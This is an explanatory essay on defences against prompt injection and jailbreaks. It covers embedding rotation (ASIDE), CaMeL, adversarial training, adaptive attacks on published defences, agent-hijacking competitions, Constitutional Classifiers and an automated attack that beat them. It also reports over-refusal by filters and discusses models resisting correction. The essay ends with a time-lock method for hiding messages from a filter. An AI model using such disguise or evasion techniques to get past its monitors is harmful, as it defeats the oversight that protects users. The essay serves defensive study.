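The rotation turns a pair such as (3, 1) into (−1, 3) and adds no weights to learn. It preserves the distances between embeddings, so two words with similar embeddings remain similar when both are data. The application must identify which text is data, as an email program can when it passes the contents of an email to the model.

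Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six open models on 51,800 ordinary examples, without any training against attacks. They first tested separation by placing an unrelated instruction in either the instruction or the data. A model does well if it follows the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. ASIDE improved this score by 12 to 44 percentage points over the same models with ordinary markers. It also reduced the average success rate of hidden instructions in four sets of attacks:

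| Attack set | Ordinary markers | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, first set | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, second set | 45% | 36% |

ASIDE's effect varied widely between models. On the second StruQ set, the attack success rate fell from 45.3% to 7.6% for Qwen3 8B but rose from 45.3% to 50.2% for Llama 2 7B. Segment embeddings, which the researchers tested in the same way, brought little or no improvement on average. The main tests used fixed sets of attacks, so they don't show how well ASIDE would resist attacks designed to defeat it.

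The improvement seems to come from the rotation. When the researchers gave the injected text the embeddings of an instruction and changed nothing else, ASIDE followed it almost twice as often.

They also trained a probe to tell instructions from data. With ASIDE, the probe was right 100% of the time at the start of processing and remained more accurate in later layers than with the other designs. Yet instructions hidden in the data still often worked. A model can therefore clearly represent which text is data and still follow instructions in that text.

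### Limiting what untrusted text can affect

A developer can also assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and limit the damage they can do. David C describes a rule from an online discussion involving Willison that when a model reads someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. If strangers can send you email, the model that reads it should be able to do only what you would let a stranger do.

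CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zürich, applies this idea in more detail. It belongs to a family of designs that keep the reading of untrusted text apart from the decisions about what to do, often by using two language models. Suppose you ask an assistant to find your builder's latest invoice and email the amount to your accountant. A system of this kind would proceed as follows:

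1. The planning model sees your request but not the builder's email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the amount, looks up the accountant's address in your contacts and sends the message.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it reaches the extraction step, it gives the email to a second model, which can't use any tools and only returns an amount.
3. The software labels each value with its origin. The amount comes from the builder's email, and the address comes from your contacts.
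4. Before sending anything, the software checks the labels against a policy, such as one that allows financial details to go only to addresses in your contacts.

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to send your bank statements to a stranger. The second model may well be fooled, but it can't send anything, and the program has no step that opens your bank statements. If the model returned the stranger's address instead of an amount, the address would carry the email's label, and the policy would not accept it as a recipient.

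The protection here comes from ordinary code, so it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with limiting which tools an agent may use. An agent allowed to send email could still leak a secret in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL checks each tool call and where its data came from.

The guarantee covers only actions that the policy forbids. A dishonest email can still state the wrong amount, and your accountant will receive it. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the policy and the software that enforces it. CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that features inherited from Python prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. It suggests using a simpler language designed for security.

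Fixing the plan in advance also rules out some useful work. If you ask an assistant to read your manager's email and do whatever it says, the steps have to depend on the email. The developer must have the assistant refuse the task, ask you to approve each action, or follow the email's instructions without approval.

### When the attacker is the user

All of these designs work best when the attacker is a third party, such as someone who wrote a web page, whose text should be treated as data. SecAlign explicitly assumes that the instruction itself is harmless. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user, whose message is supposed to be an instruction, and labelling it as one doesn't make it safe. If a user asked the assistant above for help with a weapon, the planning model would receive the request as a trusted instruction. Treating users' messages as data would stop a chatbot from following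 harmful instructions in them, but it would also stop the chatbot from following legitimate ones.

A ranking can still put the developer's rules above the user's requests. When Guo and colleagues placed a safety policy in the system message, their extra training reduced unsafe behaviour on OpenAI's safety tests from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model also became more helpful on those tests. This is perhaps the best evidence that work on separation also helps against harmful requests from users.

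Reliable separation would also weaken jailbreaks that work by impersonation, such as text forged to look like the model's own reasoning. If the model always treated that text as the user's, the text would have no more influence than any other request. But a forged conversation might still have some effect, because a model also learns from examples in its prompt, even when it correctly identifies them as the user's.

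The ranking determines which instruction takes priority when two conflict, but the model still has to detect the conflict. It is easy to check whether a response contains a PIN but much harder to judge whether a story contains usable instructions for a weapon, so nobody can say exactly which responses belong to C₁ in the set notation above. Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out of their training tasks because a short program couldn't grade them objectively. Deception is harder still, because an attacker who falsely claims to own some code creates no conflict for the model to detect.

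Wallace and colleagues also left jailbreaks out of their training, yet resistance to them rose by more than 30%. They took this as a sign that the model had learned the ranking of instructions. However, according to their appendix, they put the jailbreaks in the system message, the most trusted position. If so, no higher-ranked instruction was there to overrule them, and the ranking can't explain the improvement. The training may instead have made the model more likely to refuse anything that looked like an attack, which would also explain why it refused more harmless requests that resembled one.

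### Is the transformer at fault?

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of training can fully solve the problem while trusted and untrusted text go through the same network. They want decisions such as whether to refuse, or whether to use a tool, to stay the same when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. Their argument has three steps:

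1. The model can't perfectly tell trusted from untrusted text by its internal representation. If both are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − d), where d measures how different the two sets of representations are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap.
2. Untrusted text influences the model's decisions through attention.
3. There are endless ways to word the same request, and training can include only some of them, so good behaviour on those can't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

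The third step is correct, and it means that training alone doesn't prove that a model is safe. But the paper then concludes that the model must fail on some wording, which doesn't follow. A model may behave correctly on wordings it never saw in training, and a model that refuses everything makes the same decision however a request is worded.

The first step also has a gap, because Pant and colleagues only assume that the two kinds of text overlap in the model's internal activity. The error would be only 1% if d were 0.98, and classification is perfect at the start of ASIDE's processing, which suggests that d can get very close to 1. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an early example of the separation they call for, but hidden instructions still succeed against it.

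Their theorem does not apply to three designs: separate networks for trusted and untrusted text, attention that blocks untrusted text from certain calculations, and outside software that makes the decisions, which is roughly CaMeL's approach. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists similar ideas as directions for research: typed regions of context, blocks of data that can't act as instructions, and attention that depends on where the text came from.

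Replacing attention wouldn't separate anything by itself. Mamba, the best-known alternative to the transformer, reads tokens one at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size, called the hidden state. In simplified form, each token updates it by

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

where xₜ encodes the new token, and the model computes Aₜ and Bₜ from that token. The developer's rules and the attacker's text go into the same summary, and the attacker's tokens help determine how much of the earlier content survives. If each of them kept 90% of some component, only about 0.5% of it would remain after 50 tokens.

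*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) studies attacks on this summary. The researchers compare a Mamba model with a transformer of the same size trained on the same text. They also test Jamba, which combines the two designs, to see whether it inherits the weakness. They use the first two models without fine-tuning, so the comparison concerns how inputs disrupt a model's processing and can't show which architecture would be harder to jailbreak after safety training.

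A future architecture might enforce the separation much better than either design, which could greatly reduce prompt injection. It would help less against jailbreaks, because the decision to refuse has to depend on what the user is asking for. Whichever part of the system makes that decision must process the attacker's text, and how well it resists disguised requests depends on how accurately it interprets them.

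## Can training or greater intelligence make the model itself resistant?

A model may give harmful help because it misreads a disguised request. Its developer can train it on examples of such disguises, or wait for more capable models on the theory that they will recognize manipulation without special training. A developer can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that a successful jailbreak produces little of use.

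### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the current model, trains it on the attacks that worked, paired with the responses it should have given, and then attacks the new version. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, a paper from OpenAI, write the goal as

min over f of E[ max over t in T of L(f(t(x)), y) ]

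Here f is the model, x is an input, y is the right response and L measures the error. T is the set of changes an attacker can make to the input without changing the right response, such as rewording a request that the model should refuse. For each input, the max is the error under the most damaging change. E averages this error over inputs, and training adjusts the model to minimize that average.

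T is hard to specify because nobody can list every wording that preserves a harmful meaning. In practice, the max covers only attacks that someone has thought of or that a program can find. Zaremba and colleagues compare the result to a game of whack-a-mole, in which developers train against known attacks and attackers find new ones.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested how far the training carries over to attacks outside the loop. They turned language models into classifiers, such as spam filters, because it is obvious whether an attack on a classifier has worked. In each round, a program added 200 new attacks on the current model to a pool, and the model trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, and further rounds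 brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually held steady or improved.

The attacks used in training all added text to the end of the input. The trained models also resisted a weaker attack that was not used in training but added text in the same place. When the researchers moved the attack text to a point 90% of the way through the input, large models kept most of their resistance but small ones kept less. When they moved it to the beginning, no model reliably resisted. The models evidently had not learned to ignore misleading text wherever it appeared, though the larger ones generalized a little better.

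Safety training has a similar gap. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) found that harmful requests with the same meaning led to different safety outcomes when their structure differed, such as when a single message was spread over several turns or translated into another language. Developers can add each new structure to the training data, but only after they know about it.

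The loop can still help. After Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way, human attacks on it succeeded much less often.

### The record in image recognition

Researchers have studied adversarial training longest in image classifiers. In 2013 they reported that changes to an image, often too small for a person to see, could make a classifier mislabel it. In the best result that Zaremba and colleagues cite, from 2024, a model trained on about five billion examples correctly labelled 83.9% of ordinary images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its accuracy fell to 71% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 steps on a scale of 255, which is almost invisible.

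That was still more than ten percentage points better than earlier work. Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher on such attacks, was perhaps a little harsh when he said in 2024 that the field had written "over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

Text is harder to defend than images in one respect. In the image test, T is exactly the set of pictures within 4 steps of the original, so the defender can train against the whole set. Text has no such limit to separate a rewording of a harmful request from a different request. But text is also harder to attack automatically, because a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect, which leaves a search program with less information to guide it.

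### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such tests are misleading because a real attacker can study the defence and adapt. They tested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, using automated attacks and a competition with more than 500 participants.

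| Defence | What it does | Success of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's task | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against prompt injection | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against prompt injection | 96% |
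| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

Attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. But on a selected set of scenarios, the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them, and the search program succeeded in 69%. The researchers checked the successes by hand because automatic judges can also be fooled.

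The defences that trained the model did no better than those that only added instructions. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to training data that came from fixed or weak attacks. They say that in image recognition, only training that searches for new attacks as it proceeds has produced meaningful robustness, and then only against the kinds of attack it searched for. Their results are therefore strong evidence against training on a fixed collection of attacks, but weaker evidence against adversarial training in general.

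They are also weak evidence about practical resistance. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computing power, since they wanted to find out whether each defence worked rather than how hard it was to break. They don't consider a defence deeply secure if it fails after a day on a cluster of graphics processors, but needing that much computing power might still deter many attackers. Some of the automated attacks also used information that a developer would normally withhold, such as a filter's confidence score, though the human attackers succeeded with only limited information.

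### Can defenders outspend attackers?

If every defence yields to enough effort, what matters is how fast the required effort grows. For each size of model, Howe and colleagues compared the computing power an attacker needed for a 2% success rate with the computing power the defender had spent on adversarial training. On logarithmic scales the trends were roughly straight lines, which corresponds to

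attack cost = k · (training cost)ˢ

For every model size, s was below 1, so the compute needed for an attack grew proportionally more slowly than the compute used for training. If s were 0.6, for example, using ten times as much compute for training would only make an attack require about four times as much. The defender did even worse against an attack that wasn't used in training.

But k was higher for larger models. If a larger model tripled k, the same tenfold increase in the defender's compute would make an attack require about twelve times as much compute, and the defender would be gaining. Howe and colleagues conclude that attackers had the advantage at every model size they studied, but that defenders might eventually gain it if the trend continues.

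This is a long extrapolation from a spam classifier. The largest model in that comparison had about 12 billion weights, the attackers could read the weights, and deciding whether an email is spam is much simpler than deciding how much chemistry to explain. The comparison also leaves out how often each side must repeat its work. A developer trains a model once for all its users, while the attackers in these experiments had to start again for each input. That favours the defender, unless the attacker finds a universal jailbreak and can reuse it for many requests.

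Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more resistant. When the task was to judge whether a film review was positive, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on the spam task, one model was more vulnerable than a model less than a fiftieth of its size. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures attacks by the computing power they use, also reports that size alone doesn't consistently make models more robust, while using more computing power predictably makes attacks more successful.

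### Would a more intelligent model see through manipulation?

Xander Davies works on jailbreaks at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, he recalls that when he entered the field, people thought models might soon be smart enough to understand their situation, so that nobody could get harmful information out of them.

Greater intelligence could plausibly make a model more resistant to override. A model that mistakes an attacker's words for its own reasoning, or misses a dangerous request because it is in verse, has misunderstood something, and more capable models generally misunderstand less. The same is not plausible for deception, because no model, however intelligent, can tell who wrote a text just by reading it.

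Some people expect jailbreaks to end once models have stable goals of their own, since manipulation would interfere with almost any goal. Developers could hardly rely on this, because they would first have to give the model goals they approved of, and a model that resisted manipulation to protect its goals might resist its developer's corrections for the same reason.

There are also reasons to doubt that greater ability makes a model resistant. Howe and colleagues point out that even superhuman systems trained by reinforcement learning can lose to simple attacks. Some abilities help the attacker. Anil and colleagues found that larger models learned faster from harmful examples in the prompt, so a model that learns better from its prompt may be easier to jailbreak this way.

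In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI and the AI Security Institute held a competition in which people attacked AI agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated jobs. In one, the agent was a medical clerk that had to keep each patient's records from other patients. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly. Attacks hidden in outside material such as documents succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent.

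The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not taken part. A single attack made the models break the rules in 20% to 60% of the jobs. With ten attacks per job, most models broke the rules in nearly every job.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares each model's resistance to these attacks with its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). More capable models tended to resist a little better, but there were many exceptions. GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored much higher on tests of ability, but its resistance did not improve proportionally. The models o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in resistance.

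Gray Swan's follow-up had almost the same result. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models through hidden instructions, usually without leaving a sign of the hijacking in the agent's final answer. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its correlation with GPQA score was −0.31, so GPQA score accounted for only about 10% of the variance in success rate. With only 13 models, a correlation that weak could easily be chance.

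Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, yet attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. Among Anthropic's models, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable ones, as we would expect if intelligence helped. The success rates were 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. This comparison may be fairer because models from one company probably have more similar training, but it covers only three models, and their training may still have differed.

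The attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, whereas none of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. So Opus resisted the easier attacks, and the ones that beat it exploited a weakness most models share. In 24 of the 37 scenarios used in the main results, nobody beat Opus.

The AI Security Institute concludes that the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. Davies gives the same explanation for why his team needs more time to jailbreak some newer models. The competition results fit this conclusion, but they don't show that intelligence is irrelevant. GPQA measures knowledge of science, which has little to do with noticing that a web page contains instructions. Developers also train their models so differently that the differences could hide a real effect of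 intelligence. And the models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results can't rule out a benefit that appears only in the far more capable models released since.

### More time to reason

A developer can test the intelligence argument more directly by giving the same model more time to think. Zaremba and colleagues did this with two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage controlled by an attacker who wanted a particular wrong answer, such as 42. Longer attacks worked better, but at any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the model answered questions from web pages containing hidden instructions.

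Longer reasoning helped less against requests to misuse the model. An attacking program had up to 25 tries and usually succeeded within a few, however long the model reasoned. The program typically removed the harmful intent from the request and asked for information that an innocent person might also want. Zaremba and colleagues argue that many of the answers no longer broke OpenAI's rules, although the automatic judge counted them as successful attacks. More reasoning therefore helped most against override and did little against deception.

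Forty people also tried to jailbreak o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. Their requests concerned erotic content, illegal behaviour, extremism and self-harm. The researchers collected 20 successful prompts for each level, then tried those prompts on the other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
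| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The longest reasoning roughly doubled the attackers' work, which is useful but far short of the result on arithmetic. According to Zaremba and colleagues, a model can respond safely under attack only if it separates instructions from data, knows the rules, and applies them correctly to unfamiliar cases, and only if the rules are clear. They claim that reasoning helps only with applying the rules.

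Later studies suggest that extra reasoning works best on top of other training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that it adds more resistance to models that are already robust, and that it helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. In the first Gray Swan competition, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more resistant and had a negligible effect on o3-mini. In the 2026 follow-up, Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks on Kimi K2 with and without reasoning, and 30% of the attacks succeeded with reasoning, compared with 35% without it.

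Reasoning also creates weaknesses. Zaremba and colleagues found that an attacker can sometimes get a model to reason less, which makes other attacks more effective. This worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Developers can watch for suspiciously short reasoning.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that small open models also resist attacks better when they reason for longer, provided the reasoning stays hidden. When attackers can see the reasoning, making it longer consistently makes the models less robust. One explanation is that a model may write down dangerous details while deciding to refuse, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to do so. Companies can hide the reasoning of a closed model, but anyone who runs an open model can read all of it.

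Attackers can also forge reasoning, as Ye and colleagues showed. Among the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified in the 2026 competition, forged reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. But most of the models had their reasoning turned off, so it isn't clear how well the strategy works against a model with reasoning on.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Safety training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights and teaches the model to withhold it. A developer can instead remove documents on dangerous subjects before pretraining, so that the model never learns that material. If someone gets past its refusals, the model may try to help but have little dangerous information to give.

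*Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering harmful knowledge out of an open model's training data as a safeguard that resists tampering. An attacker who removes an open model's refusals can get at whatever it knows, but if the model never learned the harmful material, the attacker has to collect it and train the model on it. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute described this work as early evidence that filtering can prevent harmful capabilities while preserving benign ones, but said it was still unclear how targeted and effective the technique could be.

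A developer might also try to delete knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. Nasr and colleagues list unlearning among the areas where published defences keep failing against stronger tests. Filtering the training data instead avoids having to find the knowledge inside the network, but the developer must decide before an expensive training run what the model should never know.

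The sorting will also make mistakes. Suppose a collection of a billion documents contains 10,000 dangerous ones. A classifier that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would remove 9,900 dangerous documents and about five million harmless ones. Those five million are a small share of the collection, but the harmless documents most likely to be flagged are those on related subjects, so a filter for biological weapons might remove much of what the model would have learned about ordinary virology. The 100 dangerous documents it missed might still be enough to teach the model something, especially if they repeated the same facts.

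Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its context. An attacker who has a technical paper can paste it into the prompt and ask for an explanation, and an agent with a search tool may find the paper on its own. To explain the paper, the model needs only general scientific knowledge and the ability to read, which its developer wants it to have. The attacker still has to find the right source, so filtering may do more to stop a novice than an expert. A more capable model might also work out some of the missing steps from the science that the developer left in the training data.

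Filtering training data works much better for some dangers than for others. Few people need to know how to make a nerve agent, so a general-purpose model can do without the details. But finding and repairing software flaws takes largely the same knowledge as exploiting them, and removing it would make the model worse at programming. Filtering also makes vetted access more expensive. Anthropic could offer Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from one underlying model by changing the safeguards, whereas a company that filtered its data would have to train a second model, or add the knowledge back, for researchers who legitimately need it.

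## Can a separate filter stop what the model lets through?

Even if a jailbreak gets a model to produce dangerous scientific information, its developer can use a separate filter to block the answer before it reaches the user. A chat model has to follow instructions on almost any topic, while a filter might only have to recognise detailed help with chemical weapons. The filter outputs only a score, whatever instructions the text contains, so an attacker who completely fools it still has to get the recipe out of the model. A filter can also read the model's answer, which has to contain a usable recipe in some form for the attack to succeed, however the attacker disguised the request.

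These advantages help more against override than against deception. A filter that reads only the conversation has no more information than the model about who is asking, so it works best on subjects where the developer is willing to refuse everyone. Many filters are also language models themselves, so they process the attacker's text with the same weights as everything else they read. Using adaptive attacks, Nasr and colleagues beat all four of the published filters they tried. To do better, a filter would need a narrower task, better training, or both.

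### From written rules to a filter

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic builds its filters:

1. People write a "constitution", a list in plain English of what is allowed and what is not. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. The prohibited list includes acquiring, purifying and mass-producing restricted chemicals.
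2. A model without safety training writes requests in all of these categories, along with answers to them.
3. Software translates and rewords the examples and puts some of them into the form of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks.
4. The researchers fine-tune two language models on this material and on a large pool of harmless text. One becomes the input filter, which reads the prompt. The other becomes the output filter, which reads the answer while the main model is still writing it.

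The filters learn from the harmless examples what not to block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. A filter trained only on prohibited material might learn to block both.

After each token, the output filter estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Since the system can't take back what the user has already read, the later part of the training uses the highest estimate so far:

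score at token t = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ)

A harmless ending therefore can't cancel out a dangerous middle.

When a new danger appears, the developer can add a rule, generate new examples and retrain the filters without touching the main model. This takes far fewer resources than repeating the main model's safety training, and is less likely to make the model worse at other things.

### Testing the first version

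Anthropic first tested a prototype filter through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find faults. It invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part over two months. They could earn up to $15,000 by getting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if its score for relevant detail was at least half that of an answer from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

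None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required answers as detailed as the unprotected model's, no report had more than five acceptable answers. Many of the best reports seem to have succeeded more by exploiting the grading than by getting past the filters. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained answers so long that they happened to earn points.

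Sharma and colleagues argue that an amateur who got only some answers past the filter would still be well short of a weapon, because making one takes many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The real protection is probably weaker, because an attacker who gets past the filter on one step may find the next easier, and can look for missing steps elsewhere.

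The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable in a product. Its resistance to thousands of hours of attacks therefore doesn't show that a usable filter would resist them too.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons, and ran automated tests on it. Of about 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded without filters and 4.4% succeeded with them. On 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was too few to rule out chance. Refusals rose more on questions about chemistry. The filters also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

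For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a filtered version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge, in more than 300,000 conversations. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline.

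The challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try a recipe to find out whether it worked. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. Normally, it could have studied the accounts that repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weakness. But 3,700 hours is a poor estimate of the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, because it includes the work of everyone who failed, and the winning team needed less than a week.

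### Reading the request and the answer together

Further attacks on the first design exposed a weakness in using two separate filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a request through harmless material, so that the input filter missed it, or had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the request. The output filter had no access to the request, so it couldn't interpret the answer.

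Such disguises make the model's answers less accurate, because it has to do extra work while it answers. On the GPQA science test, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% under one of these attacks and 49% under another. The difference between the two worried the researchers, since it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

They replaced the pair with a single exchange filter, which judges the answer as the model writes it, together with the conversation that led to it. This took 50% more computation. They then reduced the computation with a cascade, in which a small filter checks everything and passes about 10% of exchanges to a better one. Many false alarms from the small filter are acceptable, because each leads only to a second check.

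The final version uses a probe as its first stage. The probe reads the numbers that the main model has already computed while writing, and combines them into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers from all the model's layers, training sets w and b, and σ turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. The system averages the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger a flag. For an open model of 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate filter. The probe needs so little computation because it reuses what the main model has already computed in processing the text.

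In tests, the probe and the separate filter tended to share fewer mistakes than two separate filters did. So when the probe raises an alarm, the system averages the probe's score with a separate filter's, with nearly equal weight.

Anthropic tested each design by paying people to try to get past it and obtain answers to eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues call a jailbreak high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of these questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

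| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 attempts | Cost relative to first design | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and separate filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

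The newer designs clearly need less compute, but the evidence that they resist jailbreaks better is weaker. If the final design were no better than the first, a test of 198,000 attempts would still find at most one high-risk jailbreak about 12% of the time. The combined results for the three newer designs are more convincing, with eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first design's rate. However, the questions, the rewards and the model behind the filters all changed between tests.

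Against the first design, people found four jailbreaks that answered all eight questions, taking an average of 27 hours each by their own account. They found one against the exchange filter, after 100 hours. They found none against the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours, and its only high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find. But experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty only tests what its participants can do, and they may not be the best attackers.

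The final design refused 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000, over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those refusals will not be spread evenly across users. If 1% of queries concerned chemistry or biology and all the refusals fell among them, the refusal rate for those queries would be 5%. A biologist could find the product irritating even though most customers never notice the filter.

### What an automated attack achieved

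In February 2026, UK AISI (the AI Security Institute) announced an automated attack that defeated leading filters. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that answers obtained from behind Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers scored 25.5% on average for specific technical detail about biological misuse, or 68% with some basic prompting added. Against the input filter on OpenAI's GPT-5, the average was 75.6%. The attacks cost about $330 for Anthropic's classifiers and $210 for OpenAI's filter, and both produced universal jailbreaks, which worked on questions not used to develop them.

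The low price doesn't include months of research. UK AISI says that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. The attack also took 660,000 queries in one case and 800,000 in the other, from accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. UK AISI says companies would probably ban an ordinary account after repeated alarms.

For this reason the institute recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions and using layers of protection that don't all depend on one filter. It doubts that better filters alone would stop the attack. Both companies have since added defences against the attack. The institute identifies Anthropic's system as the one that had withstood the 3,700 hours of human attacks, and gives no separate result for the newer design with probes.

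The attack shows that someone who can keep querying a filter can beat it even if its task is narrow. It is weaker evidence against a filter whose owner notices the queries. If half of 660,000 queries raised an alarm, and the developer closed an account after 100 alarms, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts.

### A parcel that takes too long to open

Filters are usually smaller and faster than the models they guard, because a filter as large as the model would double the computation needed for every answer. Some cryptographers think this difference makes filters breakable in principle.

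A filter that has less time than the model to process a prompt is like a mailroom clerk who has one minute to inspect each parcel. A sender can hide a forbidden letter in a locked box that takes an hour to open, whatever tools are used. The clerk can't read the letter in time, but the recipient, like the model, can. The clerk could still block the letter by rejecting every locked box, so the sender must also make the box look exactly like ordinary post.

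Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to build such a box. Their time-lock puzzle depends on the calculation

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

which means squaring a number r, keeping the remainder after division by n, and repeating this t times. Here n is the product of two large secret primes. Whoever chose the primes can take a shortcut to the answer. Cryptographers believe that everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and that using more computers doesn't help. If t is a billion, a model that can do a billion squarings will get the answer, while a filter limited to a million won't. The answer then serves as the key to a hidden message.

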